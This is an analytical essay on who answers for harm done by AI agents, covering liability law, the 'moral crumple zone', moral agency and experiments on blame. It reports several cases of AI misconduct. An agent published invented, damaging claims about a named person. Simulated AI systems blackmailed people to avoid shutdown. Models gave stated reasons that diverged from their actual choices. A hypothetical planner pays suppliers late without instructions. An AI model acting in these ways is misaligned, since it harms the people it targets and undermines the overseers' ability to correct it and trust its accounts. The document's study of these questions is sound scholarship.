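If only people can answer for AI, somebody has to say what they owe and to whom. In *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data* (Balkin, 2016), the constitutional lawyer Jack Balkin calls for laws that govern the people and organisations that use robots, unlike Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which governed the robots themselves. He warns against the "homunculus fallacy", the false belief that a program contains a little person with good or bad intentions.

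Balkin proposes three duties. Operators of AI systems should act as information fiduciaries towards their users and clients, which means acting in good faith and putting their interests first, as a lawyer or trustee must. Businesses that are not fiduciaries still have duties towards the general public. Above all, nobody who uses these systems should become an "algorithmic nuisance" by making other people bear the harm their activities cause, which Balkin compares to pollution. For example, a company that saves money by using careless screening software may harm job applicants whom the software wrongly rejects. The applicants would not need to prove that the program intended to discriminate, just as a factory's neighbours don't need to prove that its owner intended to pollute the river.

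Under many existing laws, liability depends on what the actor intended. If someone delegates a task to software that has no intentions, there may be no liability. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes closing this gap with objective standards, which let courts assess conduct without establishing what the actor meant. A court could presume that a program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. It could also ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care.

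Ayres and Balkin use the word "agent" but firmly support the tool view. They compare an AI program to an employee acting for a principal, and they want the law to focus on the human beings behind the program, who are "always the real parties in interest". Nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human with software. If a financial adviser must meet the highest standard of care, so must a company that uses AI to give the same advice.

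Ayres and Balkin explain why human defendants often get more lenient treatment. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth. The rule protects people who would otherwise keep quiet for fear of a lawsuit. A program has no political liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same protection.

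Suppose someone asks a chatbot to list a neighbour's crimes, and it invents several. Ayres and Balkin would treat the chatbot as a possibly defective product, not as a careless journalist. One company may have trained the original model, another adapted it and a third offered it to the public. Each would have duties that matched its role, such as choosing training data carefully, filtering harmful output, testing the system and warning users. A user who published the list would also be responsible, because users should know that such systems make things up.

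Under an objective standard, a victim knows whom to sue but may still lose. Ayres and Balkin mention the case of Mark Walters, an American radio host who sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely stated that he had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI, partly because Walters had not shown that the company was negligent.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, reach a similar conclusion, even though they accept that autonomous agents can pursue goals persistently and form new strategies. They set out factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. But they argue that the law can do this by attributing the conduct to others, which achieves the practical effects of legal personhood without granting it.

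### The tool view in law

Courts and legislatures have mostly followed this approach. In the best-known case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died in November 2022. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Another page on the website ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

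Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt, the customer, received about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts, but it is one of the clearest examples of the scapegoat barrier.

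The "agent" in *Mobley v. Workday* is a company, not an AI system. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has a disability, alleges that employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. American employment law allows claims against an employer's agent, meaning someone to whom the employer has delegated part of its work. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was such an agent because employers had delegated to it the task of rejecting or advancing candidates. She thought that distinguishing between human and software decision-makers could gut anti-discrimination laws. In May 2025 she let the age-discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants too. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

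California has barred the scapegoat defence. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute what caused the harm, argue that they could not have foreseen it, or point to someone else's share of the fault.

The exception for foreseeability could revive much of the old defence, because a developer who cannot say "the AI did it" may still say that nobody could have predicted what it would do. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that American courts should not accept this merely because the exact chain of events was novel or obscure. This is close to Johnson's point about the worm, that people who release a system they know to be unpredictable are taking a risk, even if they can't say how it will go wrong.

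The European Union relies on strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to adopt it into national law. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume it, provided the injured person shows that it is likely.

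Several provisions deal with software that changes after sale. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the product's ability to keep learning. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects caused by updates under their control, or by a failure to supply updates needed for safety. This prevents a company from blaming the system itself for what it learned later. However, a manufacturer can generally escape liability if scientific knowledge was not advanced enough for the defect to be discovered.

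The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or damage to reputation, so it would not have helped Moffatt or Mobley, or Shambaugh after MJ Rathbun's post. The European Commission proposed a companion directive to help people bring fault-based claims over AI, but abandoned it in 2025.

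### The moral crumple zone

A rule that some human must answer for the machine leaves open which human, and the easiest one to find is often the person nearest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system may similarly absorb the blame and protect the technology and its makers, despite having had little control.

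One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, but Elish points to the automation, which had left them with little practice at flying by hand and then suddenly returned control to them in a confusing situation. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, a history of autopilot and cruise control, similarly found that people kept focusing on human responsibility even as machines took over more of the work.

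The operators of the Therac-25 radiation machine were in a similar position. One of them testified that she had become used to its many cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety, so she failed to notice when it was set to overdose a patient. The employee in the invented payment system could easily become a crumple zone too. He has to approve 400 payments in an eight-hour day, which gives him 72 seconds for each. If he approves a fraudulent invoice, his signature will be on it, while the people who set his workload will be harder to identify.

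Companies can use the arguments for the tool view to shift blame onto employees or users, which is a serious problem for the view. Bryson would punish the person who chooses to let a system operate autonomously. That person could be the executive who approved the project, but a company would probably prefer to blame the employee who pressed the button. Cooper and colleagues recognise this danger and add "the human user as scapegoat" to Nissenbaum's complaint about blaming computers. They give the example of Tesla, where claims that drivers misused Autopilot could obscure the company's responsibility for a misleading design.

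Their solution is strict liability for those best placed to prevent harm. This would give manufacturers a reason to take extraordinary care, and victims would no longer bear losses that might otherwise pass for bad luck. A court would not need to decide how much blame each of the many people involved deserved. *Moffatt* was a negligence claim, but it shows the same idea on a small scale, because Air Canada paid and nobody had to find the employee who set up the chatbot.

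The reply works well for compensation but less well for punishment. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its drivers. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had some control and failed to use it, so she is not a pure example of a moral crumple zone. Still, only she faced a criminal penalty for a failure that investigators had also traced to her employer.

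### MJ Rathbun before the operator came forward

For six days after the AI agent MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh, nobody knew who was running it. On the tool view, somebody was accountable the whole time but had not yet been identified. The view therefore predicts that an investigation would eventually lead to a person who had made choices about the agent and could be asked to justify them. Until then, anyone who blamed MJ Rathbun would be helping that person avoid accountability.

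Both predictions held up fairly well. When the operator came forward, the most useful disclosures were about their own instructions and lack of supervision. The agent's comment denying that the operator was responsible is an example of Nissenbaum's scapegoat barrier, except that the agent offered itself as the scapegoat. Ayres and Balkin's standards would also apply fairly easily. A court could ask whether a reasonable person would let such an agent publish posts about named people without reading them first, and it would not have to work out what the agent meant.

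None of this would have revealed the operator's name. In the United States, Shambaugh could have sued an unknown defendant and asked a court to order GitHub and other companies to reveal what they knew. But this is slow and expensive for a volunteer, and the operator had spread the agent's work across several model providers. California's law would stop an operator from blaming the agent's autonomy, but only once the operator was in court. If the victim sued OpenClaw's developers instead, Europe's Product Liability Directive would not help, because it excludes damage to reputation and free software supplied outside a commercial activity.

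In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan writes that legal systems have given personality to non-human entities for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols, rivers and the Islamic charitable endowments known as waqfs. In each case, the law could find, question, prosecute and replace the human officeholders. The central difficulty with AI agents, in her view, is that they can act in the world without any legal status, and sometimes without an identifiable human responsible for them. She concludes that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that the real question is enforcement.

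The tool view therefore depends on someone recording who is responsible for an agent before it acts. For example, a code-hosting site could require a verified owner for every automated account and disclose the owner's name if a court ordered it. Shambaugh had no such record to consult in February 2026.

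## The case for holding an AI agent itself accountable

A register of owners would not help if an AI agent outlived its owner, or if the owner had registered under a false name. Some philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists therefore want to hold the agent itself accountable. They make three claims. The moral claim is that an AI system could meet the conditions for moral responsibility that people meet. The legal claim is that a court could impose duties or sanctions on an AI agent without deciding whether it has a mind. The design claim is that engineers should build agents that can explain their conduct to others and ask others to explain theirs. Someone can accept one claim and reject the others. For example, a bank could require its agents to explain every payment even if its directors believed that software can never deserve blame.

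### Could an AI system be morally responsible?

The moral claim often rests on a comparison with companies. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, discusses the Herald of Free Enterprise, a passenger ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the courts held no one responsible to a degree that seemed fitting. List thinks treating the company itself as responsible could have solved this problem.

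List argues that companies really are agents. He defines an intentional agent as something that has beliefs and goals and acts on both. Social scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without describing them this way, and List takes this as a provisional reason to think the description is true. He says the same of sophisticated AI systems.

List sets three conditions for an entity to be responsible. It must be a moral agent, meaning that it can judge its choices to be right or wrong and respond appropriately to those judgements. It must have the information it needs to make those judgements, or reasonable access to it. And it must have enough control to choose between its options. Being an agent is not enough, since animals have beliefs and goals too. Nor can people make something responsible because it would be convenient to blame it. If a hurricane destroys a town and no human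 is at fault, the hurricane is still not responsible.

List thinks a well-organised company can meet these conditions. It has a compliance department and perhaps an ethics committee, and it gives reasons when outsiders challenge its conduct. One objection is that a company responds to moral reasons only because its employees do. List replies that what matters is whether the company as a whole responds, and that an AI system might do so by some other mechanism.

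The comparison with companies shows that a morally responsible AI system is conceivable. But a company gets its capacity for moral judgement by employing people who already have it. An AI system must get it in some other way, and the existence of responsible companies is no evidence that it can. List acknowledges part of this difference when he notes that people make up a company but usually only design and deploy an AI system.

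### Testing today's agents

List did not claim in 2021 that any existing system met his conditions. Today's language-model agents come closer, at least on the surface. They can discuss whether an action is wrong, and MJ Rathbun apologised for its attack on Scott Shambaugh. But a moral agent must also be able to act on its judgements. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier simulations in which AI systems with harmless business goals used blackmail to avoid being shut down. The systems acknowledged that this was unethical but treated it as necessary.

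That alone does not show that they lacked moral agency, because people also do things they know to be wrong. A more serious problem is that someone else can easily change a model's judgements. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues gave three small open models extra training on about 2,900 examples of norms about fairness and cheating. One version of each model learned the norms as people had written them, and another learned them in reverse. The reversed training shifted the models' usual justifications from safety towards self-interest. A system prompt, a standing instruction the model reads before anything else, could suppress this pattern or bring it out. If an operator can reverse a system's moral outlook with a few lines of text, the outlook seems to belong more to the operator than to the system. Larger models may be harder to change this way.

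Whether an agent meets the knowledge condition depends on the task. If the planner in the hypothetical payment system sees an invoice but cannot check the supplier's bank account, it cannot know that the account is fraudulent. MJ Rathbun has less of an excuse, since it could search the web and still invented details about Shambaugh. List also says that a brainwashed agent would not be fully responsible, and a model deliberately trained on reversed norms is in a similar position.

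Johnson argued that computers lack the freedom that moral agents need. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will*, offers a less demanding account, in which an agent has free will if it has beliefs and goals, can choose between different courses of action, and acts on those beliefs and goals. Judges already use something like this test when they treat a premeditated crime differently from harm done by a sleepwalker, without asking whether the laws of physics determined the crime. For List, an AI system passes if the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as making choices. He leaves open whether any current system passes.

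List's account answers Johnson's point about determinism, since human bodies also consist of mindless parts. It gives weaker support for moral agency, because a chess program might have beliefs, goals and choices in List's sense without any idea of right and wrong. Under List's conditions, it is reasonable to say that today's agents have knowledge and control in some tasks, but there is much less reason to say that they have moral judgement of their own.

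List's practical proposal does not depend on their passing. He wants regulators to permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system, or a legal representative who takes over its responsibility, is fit to be held responsible and has assets or insurance to back this up. Where neither arrangement is realistic, owners or operators could face strict liability. A published reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, objects that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check an AI system's quality. A hospital can find out whether a diagnostic program is accurate without finding out whether it is a moral agent. And if a human representative pays whenever the program does harm, the victim gains nothing from the claim that the program was also responsible.

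### Legal duties without a mind

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might eventually be given legal status as "electronic persons". One worry is that a robot with legal duties would also acquire rights. According to *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), the legal philosopher Migle Laukyte has argued that giving corporations rights meant for individual humans was a mistake, and that giving artificial agents the same rights would repeat it.

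In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) think that lawmakers can separate the duties of personhood from its rights. They describe personhood as a bundle of obligations that a society assigns for practical reasons, and compare it with property, where someone may have the right to use land but not to sell it. Similarly, a court could have the power to sanction an AI agent that had no right to vote, without anyone first having to decide whether the agent was conscious. Like Bryson, they regard legal status as something people choose to grant, but they think granting it would sometimes be useful.

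Leibo and colleagues' main example is an agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers. Its owner dies, it keeps running, and years later it causes harm. They compare this with maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship. Shipowners may live abroad or conceal their ownership through a chain of companies, so a claimant can sue the ship itself. If nobody comes forward to defend the ship, the court can sell it to pay the claim. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could similarly seize an AI agent's operating funds or "arrest" its software.

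For this to work, people must be able to find the agent and deal with it. Leibo and colleagues call this addressability and suggest official registration or a cryptographic identity. The comparison with ships is weaker on payment. A ship is valuable and can be in only one harbour at a time, so its owner has a strong reason to appear in court. MJ Rathbun ran on free software and had no known funds to compensate Shambaugh. If a court had seized its files, its operator could have started another copy. Arrest would be more effective against an agent with a large balance at a bank that obeyed court orders.

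In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties*, O'Keefe (2025) argues that developers should build AI agents that refuse to break the law for their users. This requires defining what would count as an agent breaking the law, but the law imposes duties on persons, and an AI agent is not one. He writes that telling AI systems to follow the law is currently like telling cows to follow it. He proposes making AI agents "legal actors", which would have duties but no rights.

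The obvious alternative is a legal fiction in which a court treats an agent as having broken the law if a human who did the same thing would have broken it. O'Keefe accepts that this would be easier to introduce, but he expects it to become harder to apply as agents do things that no human can. An agent may copy itself, erase its own memory or deal with hundreds of people at once, and a jury would struggle to imagine a person doing the same. The fiction also could not support laws written only for AI, since no human could break them.

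O'Keefe also makes an argument that could appeal to supporters of the tool view. An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, but only if an employee has committed one. To apply this rule to companies that use AI agents, lawyers must be able to say that the agent violated a duty. He admits that courts could use a fiction here too, but thinks real duties would be simpler.

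Gervais and Nay think the law does not need to give the agent duties. They argue that legal intent has never meant a person's actual state of mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to take him seriously. American statutes on electronic commerce already recognise contracts that software makes without human review. The intent comes from the decision to use the software for that purpose. Gervais and Nay use the same reasoning to attribute an agent's conduct to the people or company it serves.

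Suppose the planner in the payment system finds that the company earns interest by paying small suppliers 60 days late, and starts doing so without instructions. The law requires payment within 30 days. Under O'Keefe's approach, the planner itself has broken the law, its developers should have built it to refuse, and a court could hold the company liable as the planner's employer. Gervais and Nay would treat the late payments as the company's own conduct. Leibo and colleagues' proposal would matter mainly if the company had disappeared and the planner was still running with money in an account. Under any of these approaches, a supplier would sue the company while it still exists.

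### Agents that give and demand accounts

Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, argue that most work on AI accountability treats software as something for people to track and control. They want an agent that can itself take part in an accountability relationship by working out what it owes to whom, giving an account when asked, and demanding one from other agents or from people.

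They divide accountability into three phases (reporting, questioning and judgement), which closely match Bovens's definition. During the questioning, the actor can point to circumstances beyond its control. In its judgement, the forum may impose a sanction, or it may instead require compensation, correction of the error or a change in procedure. Beforehand, an agent must also decide which information to keep in case someone asks for it.

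In the payment system, a checker might ask the planner why it proposes sending £18,000 to an account the supplier has never used. The planner answers that the supplier emailed new bank details, and shows the message. The checker asks whether anyone has confirmed them by telephone, and the planner says no. The checker rejects the payment and gives the planner a new rule that an employee must confirm every change of bank details. This exchange would prevent both this fraud and the next one, and Cranefield and Oren see such learning as a major purpose of accountability.

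However, the exchange does not make anyone accountable to the supplier. For Novelli and colleagues, accountability requires outside scrutiny, and a company whose agents question one another is still scrutinising itself. The supplier benefits indirectly, because the company will have a better record to produce if a court asks for one.

An agent's account must also be true. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues suggest treating an AI system as a "proxy actor", whose stated reasons give auditors an account to examine, without claiming that it is morally responsible. They gave three models 100 dilemmas. In half of these, an AI assistant discovers that its user is hiding something from a partner, such as a debt or an addiction, and must either conceal the secret or reveal it. In all three models, the stated reasons diverged systematically from the chosen action. Models with reversed training also used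 safety phrases such as "setting boundaries" to justify keeping quiet.

Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues reply that a forum judges the explanation an actor offers, since it cannot see the actor's inner workings. That is only partly true of human forums, because a tribunal also compares a witness's explanation with documents and other testimony. List recommends something similar for AI, an "ethical black box" like a flight recorder that records what a system sensed and did. In the MJ Rathbun case, the public had the agent's apology and GitHub's activity logs but not the full record of what the model had read and written.

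### Sanctions for something that cannot suffer

Critics doubt that any of this counts as accountability. An AI agent has no money of its own, feels no remorse and does not fear punishment. Bryson argued that no penalty would matter to software. The philosopher Robert Sparrow similarly argued that nobody can hold an autonomous weapon responsible because nobody can punish it.

An AI agent's lack of money is the easiest problem to fix. A legislature could require every agent in a high-stakes setting to have a deposit or insurance, as List suggests. But a person or company would have to pay for it, so the requirement would mainly settle in advance which person or company pays.

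An AI agent's lack of remorse matters most to the claim that it is morally accountable. *Guilty Artificial Minds* quotes the view that a fully fledged moral agent must be capable of guilt and indignation. Companies face the same objection, and courts still fine them. But an apology from something that cannot feel sorry may be worth little to the victim, especially if it then carries on as before, as the AI agent MJ Rathbun did.

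Supporters of accountable agents argue that a sanction can work without fear, because it only needs to change behaviour. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to prioritise tasks for which it is accountable, because it will try to avoid sanctions. The agent need not feel anything to do this, just as a chess program can protect its queen without dreading the loss.

This answer works for an agent whose designers have built the penalty into its calculations. It is less convincing for a language-model agent, which will respond to a penalty only if the penalty appears in the text the model reads or affects its later training. Suppose a court had fined the agent MJ Rathbun in February 2026. Unless somebody added a note to its files or retrained the model, the fine would not have changed its next session. The person who added the note would be the one correcting the agent, much as in Floridi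 and Sanders's proposals for monitoring and modifying software.

Building an agent that cares about sanctions is also risky, because it may try to avoid being caught. In the blackmail simulations, the systems threatened people when faced with a shutdown. Human offenders hide evidence too, but a company can remove an agent's access or change its instructions without relying on threats, so it makes more sense to sanction whoever can change the agent.

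### Does calling AI an agent let people off?

Another objection is that people will blame the machine and forget whoever built or used it. Several relevant experiments give participants vignettes, which are short invented stories, and ask how much blame each party deserves.

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) gave participants stories about cars that killed a pedestrian. Each shared-control car had a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved. Participants blamed whichever driver had made the mistake, with no reliable difference between humans and machines.

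The results changed when the main driver made a mistake and the second driver failed to correct it. In an experiment with 786 participants, the machine scored 68 out of 100 for blame and causal responsibility when machines filled both roles. It scored 57 when it drove and a human was supposed to intervene, and 53 when the roles were reversed. In another experiment, with 382 participants, the human scored about 17 points more than the machine when they shared control of the car. The difference was under 3 points in a later experiment with 2,000 participants, so its size is uncertain.

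This is closer to Elish's moral crumple zone than to excusing people, because the human in the car received the most blame. But Awad and colleagues combined ratings of the car with ratings of the company that designed it, so lower blame for the "machine" also meant lower blame for the manufacturer. They concluded that juries might fail to regulate faulty automation properly and that national rules might be needed.

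Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, tested a much simpler AI, a driving assistant that gave warnings by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. Their 746 participants rated responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100. In stories that ended in a crash, the driver's rating was 28 points lower when the assistant was active than when it was inactive, and the assistant's was 47 points higher. When the driver avoided a crash, the assistant's rating was 137 points higher. Participants gave it this credit even though most described it as a tool.

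Longin and colleagues then gave 194 people the crash stories with the word "AI" removed. Participants no longer assigned responsibility to the device when it was active. Their rating of the driver's responsibility still fell by 17 points, although this drop was not reliable in the main statistical analysis. The AI label clearly increased the responsibility assigned to the device, but it is less clear how much it reduced the driver's. After a crash, participants still held the driver much more responsible than the active AI assistant.

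More recent work covers agents that choose their own methods. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments about an AI system that hacks bank accounts to make money. In the second, about 160 British and American participants each read one of three versions of the scenario and rated each party's blame from 0 to 100.

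| Who decided what | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user chose the goal, and the AI chose the hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both | 49 | 73 |

The user in the second version had asked only for money, so a lower rating was reasonable. But participants' blame of the user hardly changed when the AI chose the goal as well. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer, a company that had either ignored its safety test results or failed to run the tests. Participants saw the AI as a cause but still blamed the company, which they rated as a major cause. Their ratings of the user fell, while those of the AI stayed about the same.

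The level of description also affected the results. The last experiment used the same story but divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, this change lowered the user's average blame from 50 to 28, even though the user had done nothing different and participants did not have to divide a fixed total of blame among the parties.

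American law does not let jurors assign fault to software, but that rule does not necessarily shift the blame to the company behind it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases involving generative AI, including a voice-cloning scam and the deletion of business data, and to divide the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. Of the 190 participants in the main analysis, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then told all participants that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again.

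Two participants who judged a case about a leaked manuscript both initially assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When they divided the fault without the AI, one moved its share to the company, which then had 55%. The other assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. If the loss were $100,000 and the court deducted the victim's share of the fault, the second participant's change would reduce the victim's compensation from $90,000 to $75,000.

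In 71 of the 97 judgements that had given the AI some fault, participants moved at least part of it to the victim or the user. Some of those participants had only scaled up everyone's share in proportion. On a stricter measure that allows for this, the figure was 26 out of 95. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues propose a narrow rule that would let victims recover all their damages from any party at fault that had deployed or used generative AI without reasonable care. They also discuss adding the AI's share to the company's, as courts add an employee's share to the employer's. Jurors would then have to say how much fault the AI had, even if the company always paid for it.

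Delegation might also affect what people do before any harm occurs. A manager who would never falsify an expense claim herself might tell an agent to recover as much money as possible and let it decide how. These experiments cannot show whether people behave like this, because the participants judged someone else's conduct.

Vignettes are good at showing how one change in a story affects people's judgements. They are less useful for predicting what happens after a real accident, because participants know exactly what each party did. In the MJ Rathbun case, that was the main thing in dispute. Participants also usually answer alone, without hearing lawyers or deliberating with other jurors, and asking them about the AI's blame may lead them to assume that blaming it makes sense. Above all, how people assign blame in these experiments does not settle how they ought to assign it.

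*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) argues that recognising agency in software can help people see their own responsibility. Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree. A system has more of it if people give it a goal without saying how to achieve it, if it acts on the world without a human in between, if it behaves as though pursuing an objective, and if it plans over a long period. None of these makes it morally responsible. Chan and colleagues compare the people behind such a system to an employer who is liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. They also warn that people who rule out machine agency altogether will fail to notice when they are handing control to machines.

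The experiments give some reason for caution because many participants did not separate agency from blame. Investigators can deliberately separate them by asking who made each choice that gave the system its independence. MJ Rathbun's operator let it publish without review and did not specify how it should handle a rejection, and OpenClaw's developers let the agent rewrite its own personality file. Someone who insisted that the agent was only following instructions could overlook these decisions, because none of them was an instruction to attack anyone.

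## The case for describing the whole sociotechnical system

The participants in those experiments could usually find someone who had made a bad choice, such as a driver who swerved or a company that ignored its safety tests. But some harms come only from the combination of several people's or programs' actions, each reasonable in itself. Supporters of the system view argue that an investigator who examines the parts one at a time will find nothing wrong with any of them.

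Suppose the two checker agents in the invented payment system originally did the same job, and a manager decided that one approval was enough, so that a slow checker would not delay payments. Six months later an engineer wanted more thorough checks, so she had one checker examine amounts and the other examine bank details. Both changes were sensible. But if an invoice now has the right amount and a fraudster's bank account, the checker that examines amounts follows its instructions and approves it, and that one approval is enough to send the money to the fraudster. Someone can find the fault only by looking at the manager's rule and the engineer's change together.

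### Harm from harmless acts

Floridi and Sanders argued in 2004 that software could be a moral agent. In *Distributed Morality in an Information Society*, Floridi (2012) compared harms of this kind to knowledge that a group has but none of its members has alone. One person knows that either the car is in the garage or Jill has taken it. Another knows that the car is not in the garage. Together, these facts imply that Jill has the car, though neither person knows it. Floridi argued that good and evil can also arise from a group in this way.

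On his account, most acts are too small to matter morally, but many small acts can together cross the threshold at which they do. Most of his examples are of small acts that add up to something good. The Co-operative Bank in Britain offered charity credit cards that gave 25p for every £100 spent. Someone who spent £1,000 a month would raise only £30 a year, yet the bank's Oxfam cards contributed £3 million between 1994 and 2007. Risky acts can also stay below the threshold. A driver who speeds on a motorway often harms nobody, but only because the other drivers are careful, and the road can safely take only so many speeding drivers.

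In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi (2016) defines a distributed moral action as a good or evil action that results from individually morally neutral interactions. The agents can be people, programs or a mixture of the two, such as a team working through a software platform. One example is the tragedy of the commons, in which each herder's few animals do no damage but all the animals together ruin the shared pasture.

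Floridi thinks that moral philosophers have neglected such cases because they concentrate on intention, which does not carry over from the parts to the whole. He makes the point with two inferences that fail:

- Alice means to cause *a*, and *a* causes *b*. It does not follow that Alice means to cause *b*.
- Alice means to cause *a*, Bob means to cause *b*, and *a* and *b* together cause *C*. It does not follow that Alice and Bob mean to cause *C*.

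In the payment system, the manager meant to speed up payments and the engineer meant to improve the checks. Together they let the fraud through, but neither meant to, and they had no joint plan to. If responsibility requires intention, nobody is responsible for the loss.

This argument is somewhat incomplete, because people also blame one another for carelessness. The engineer did not intend the fraud, but her employer might reasonably ask why she did not read the approval rule before she changed the checkers. Ayres and Balkin's objective standards work the same way. Floridi's argument is therefore most useful where everyone took reasonable care and the harm happened anyway.

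His alternative is to start with whoever or whatever the action affects. In his analogy, people can judge the cook, the cooking or the food. He imagines a simple machine with four states, one bad and one good, which moves between them when someone presses a button. An observer can tell whether the machine has moved to a better or worse state without knowing who pressed the buttons or why. Likewise, a supplier whose money went to a fraudster is worse off whatever anyone at the company intended.

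### Passing responsibility back

To decide who should answer for such an outcome, Floridi borrows an idea from the training of neural networks. A neural network passes its input forward through layers of simple units to produce an output. If the output is wrong, the training program works backwards, calculates how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts it. This is called back-propagation. Floridi treats a group of agents as a network of this kind and proposes five steps:

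1. Identify the distributed moral action.
2. Identify the network of agents that caused it.
3. Pass responsibility back, so that every agent in the network is by default equally and fully responsible.
4. Correct the outcome.
5. Repeat these steps until the outcome is satisfactory.

For the misdirected payment, the network includes the manager, the engineer and the employee who approved it. At the third step, each of them is fully responsible, so their shares do not have to add up to 100%. The company might then require both checkers to approve every payment. If this delayed payment to too many honest suppliers, the company would repeat the steps and try something else. A society makes its corrections through laws, codes of conduct and incentives.

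The comparison with neural networks fails at the third step. Back-propagation gives each connection its own share of the error, which may be close to zero, while Floridi gives every agent maximum responsibility by default. He takes this from strict liability, which the law has long applied to animal keepers and makers of defective products. He borrows only the idea that someone can be responsible without being at fault. Whether they also owe damages or a fine is a separate question. Agents may still have less responsibility than others, or none if they can show that they had no part in the interactions that led to the harm.

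An agent can belong to the network if it can act on its own, interact with others and learn from those interactions, which are the three tests from the 2004 paper. Some software could therefore qualify. Floridi and Sanders had said that software could be accountable without being morally responsible, but the 2016 article moves more directly from being the source of an outcome to being morally answerable for it. For a checker agent, being morally answerable can hardly mean more than that somebody should correct it.

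People can also change their behaviour in advance, which is the effect Floridi most wants. He proposes announcing the rule publicly to make it common knowledge, which in logic means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. If the engineer knew that she and the manager would each answer for whatever the payment system did, she would have a good reason to ask him how approvals worked before she changed the checkers, which might prevent the fraud.

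Floridi describes the harm at the level of the whole network but holds its members responsible for it. He writes that the responsibility remains "theirs" and does not become "its". List, by contrast, would hold a ferry company responsible as a company, and Kroll found responsibility for the lost Ariane rocket at the level of the space agency. Floridi's approach has an advantage when the network has no legal identity. The people behind the agent MJ Rathbun included an anonymous operator, the developers of OpenClaw and several model providers, and no court could summon them as a single body. But a company's legal liability better serves a victim who wants one solvent defendant.

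### Three cyclists and four boats

Floridi illustrates his proposal with two decisions of the Dutch Supreme Court. Dutch traffic rules let two cyclists ride side by side if they do not endanger anyone. When a third joins them, the row becomes a hazard, although any two would have been safe. In 1948 the court held all three entirely responsible, not just the third, because any of them could very easily put things right by dropping back. Since then, cyclists riding in pairs have had a reason to watch for others joining them.

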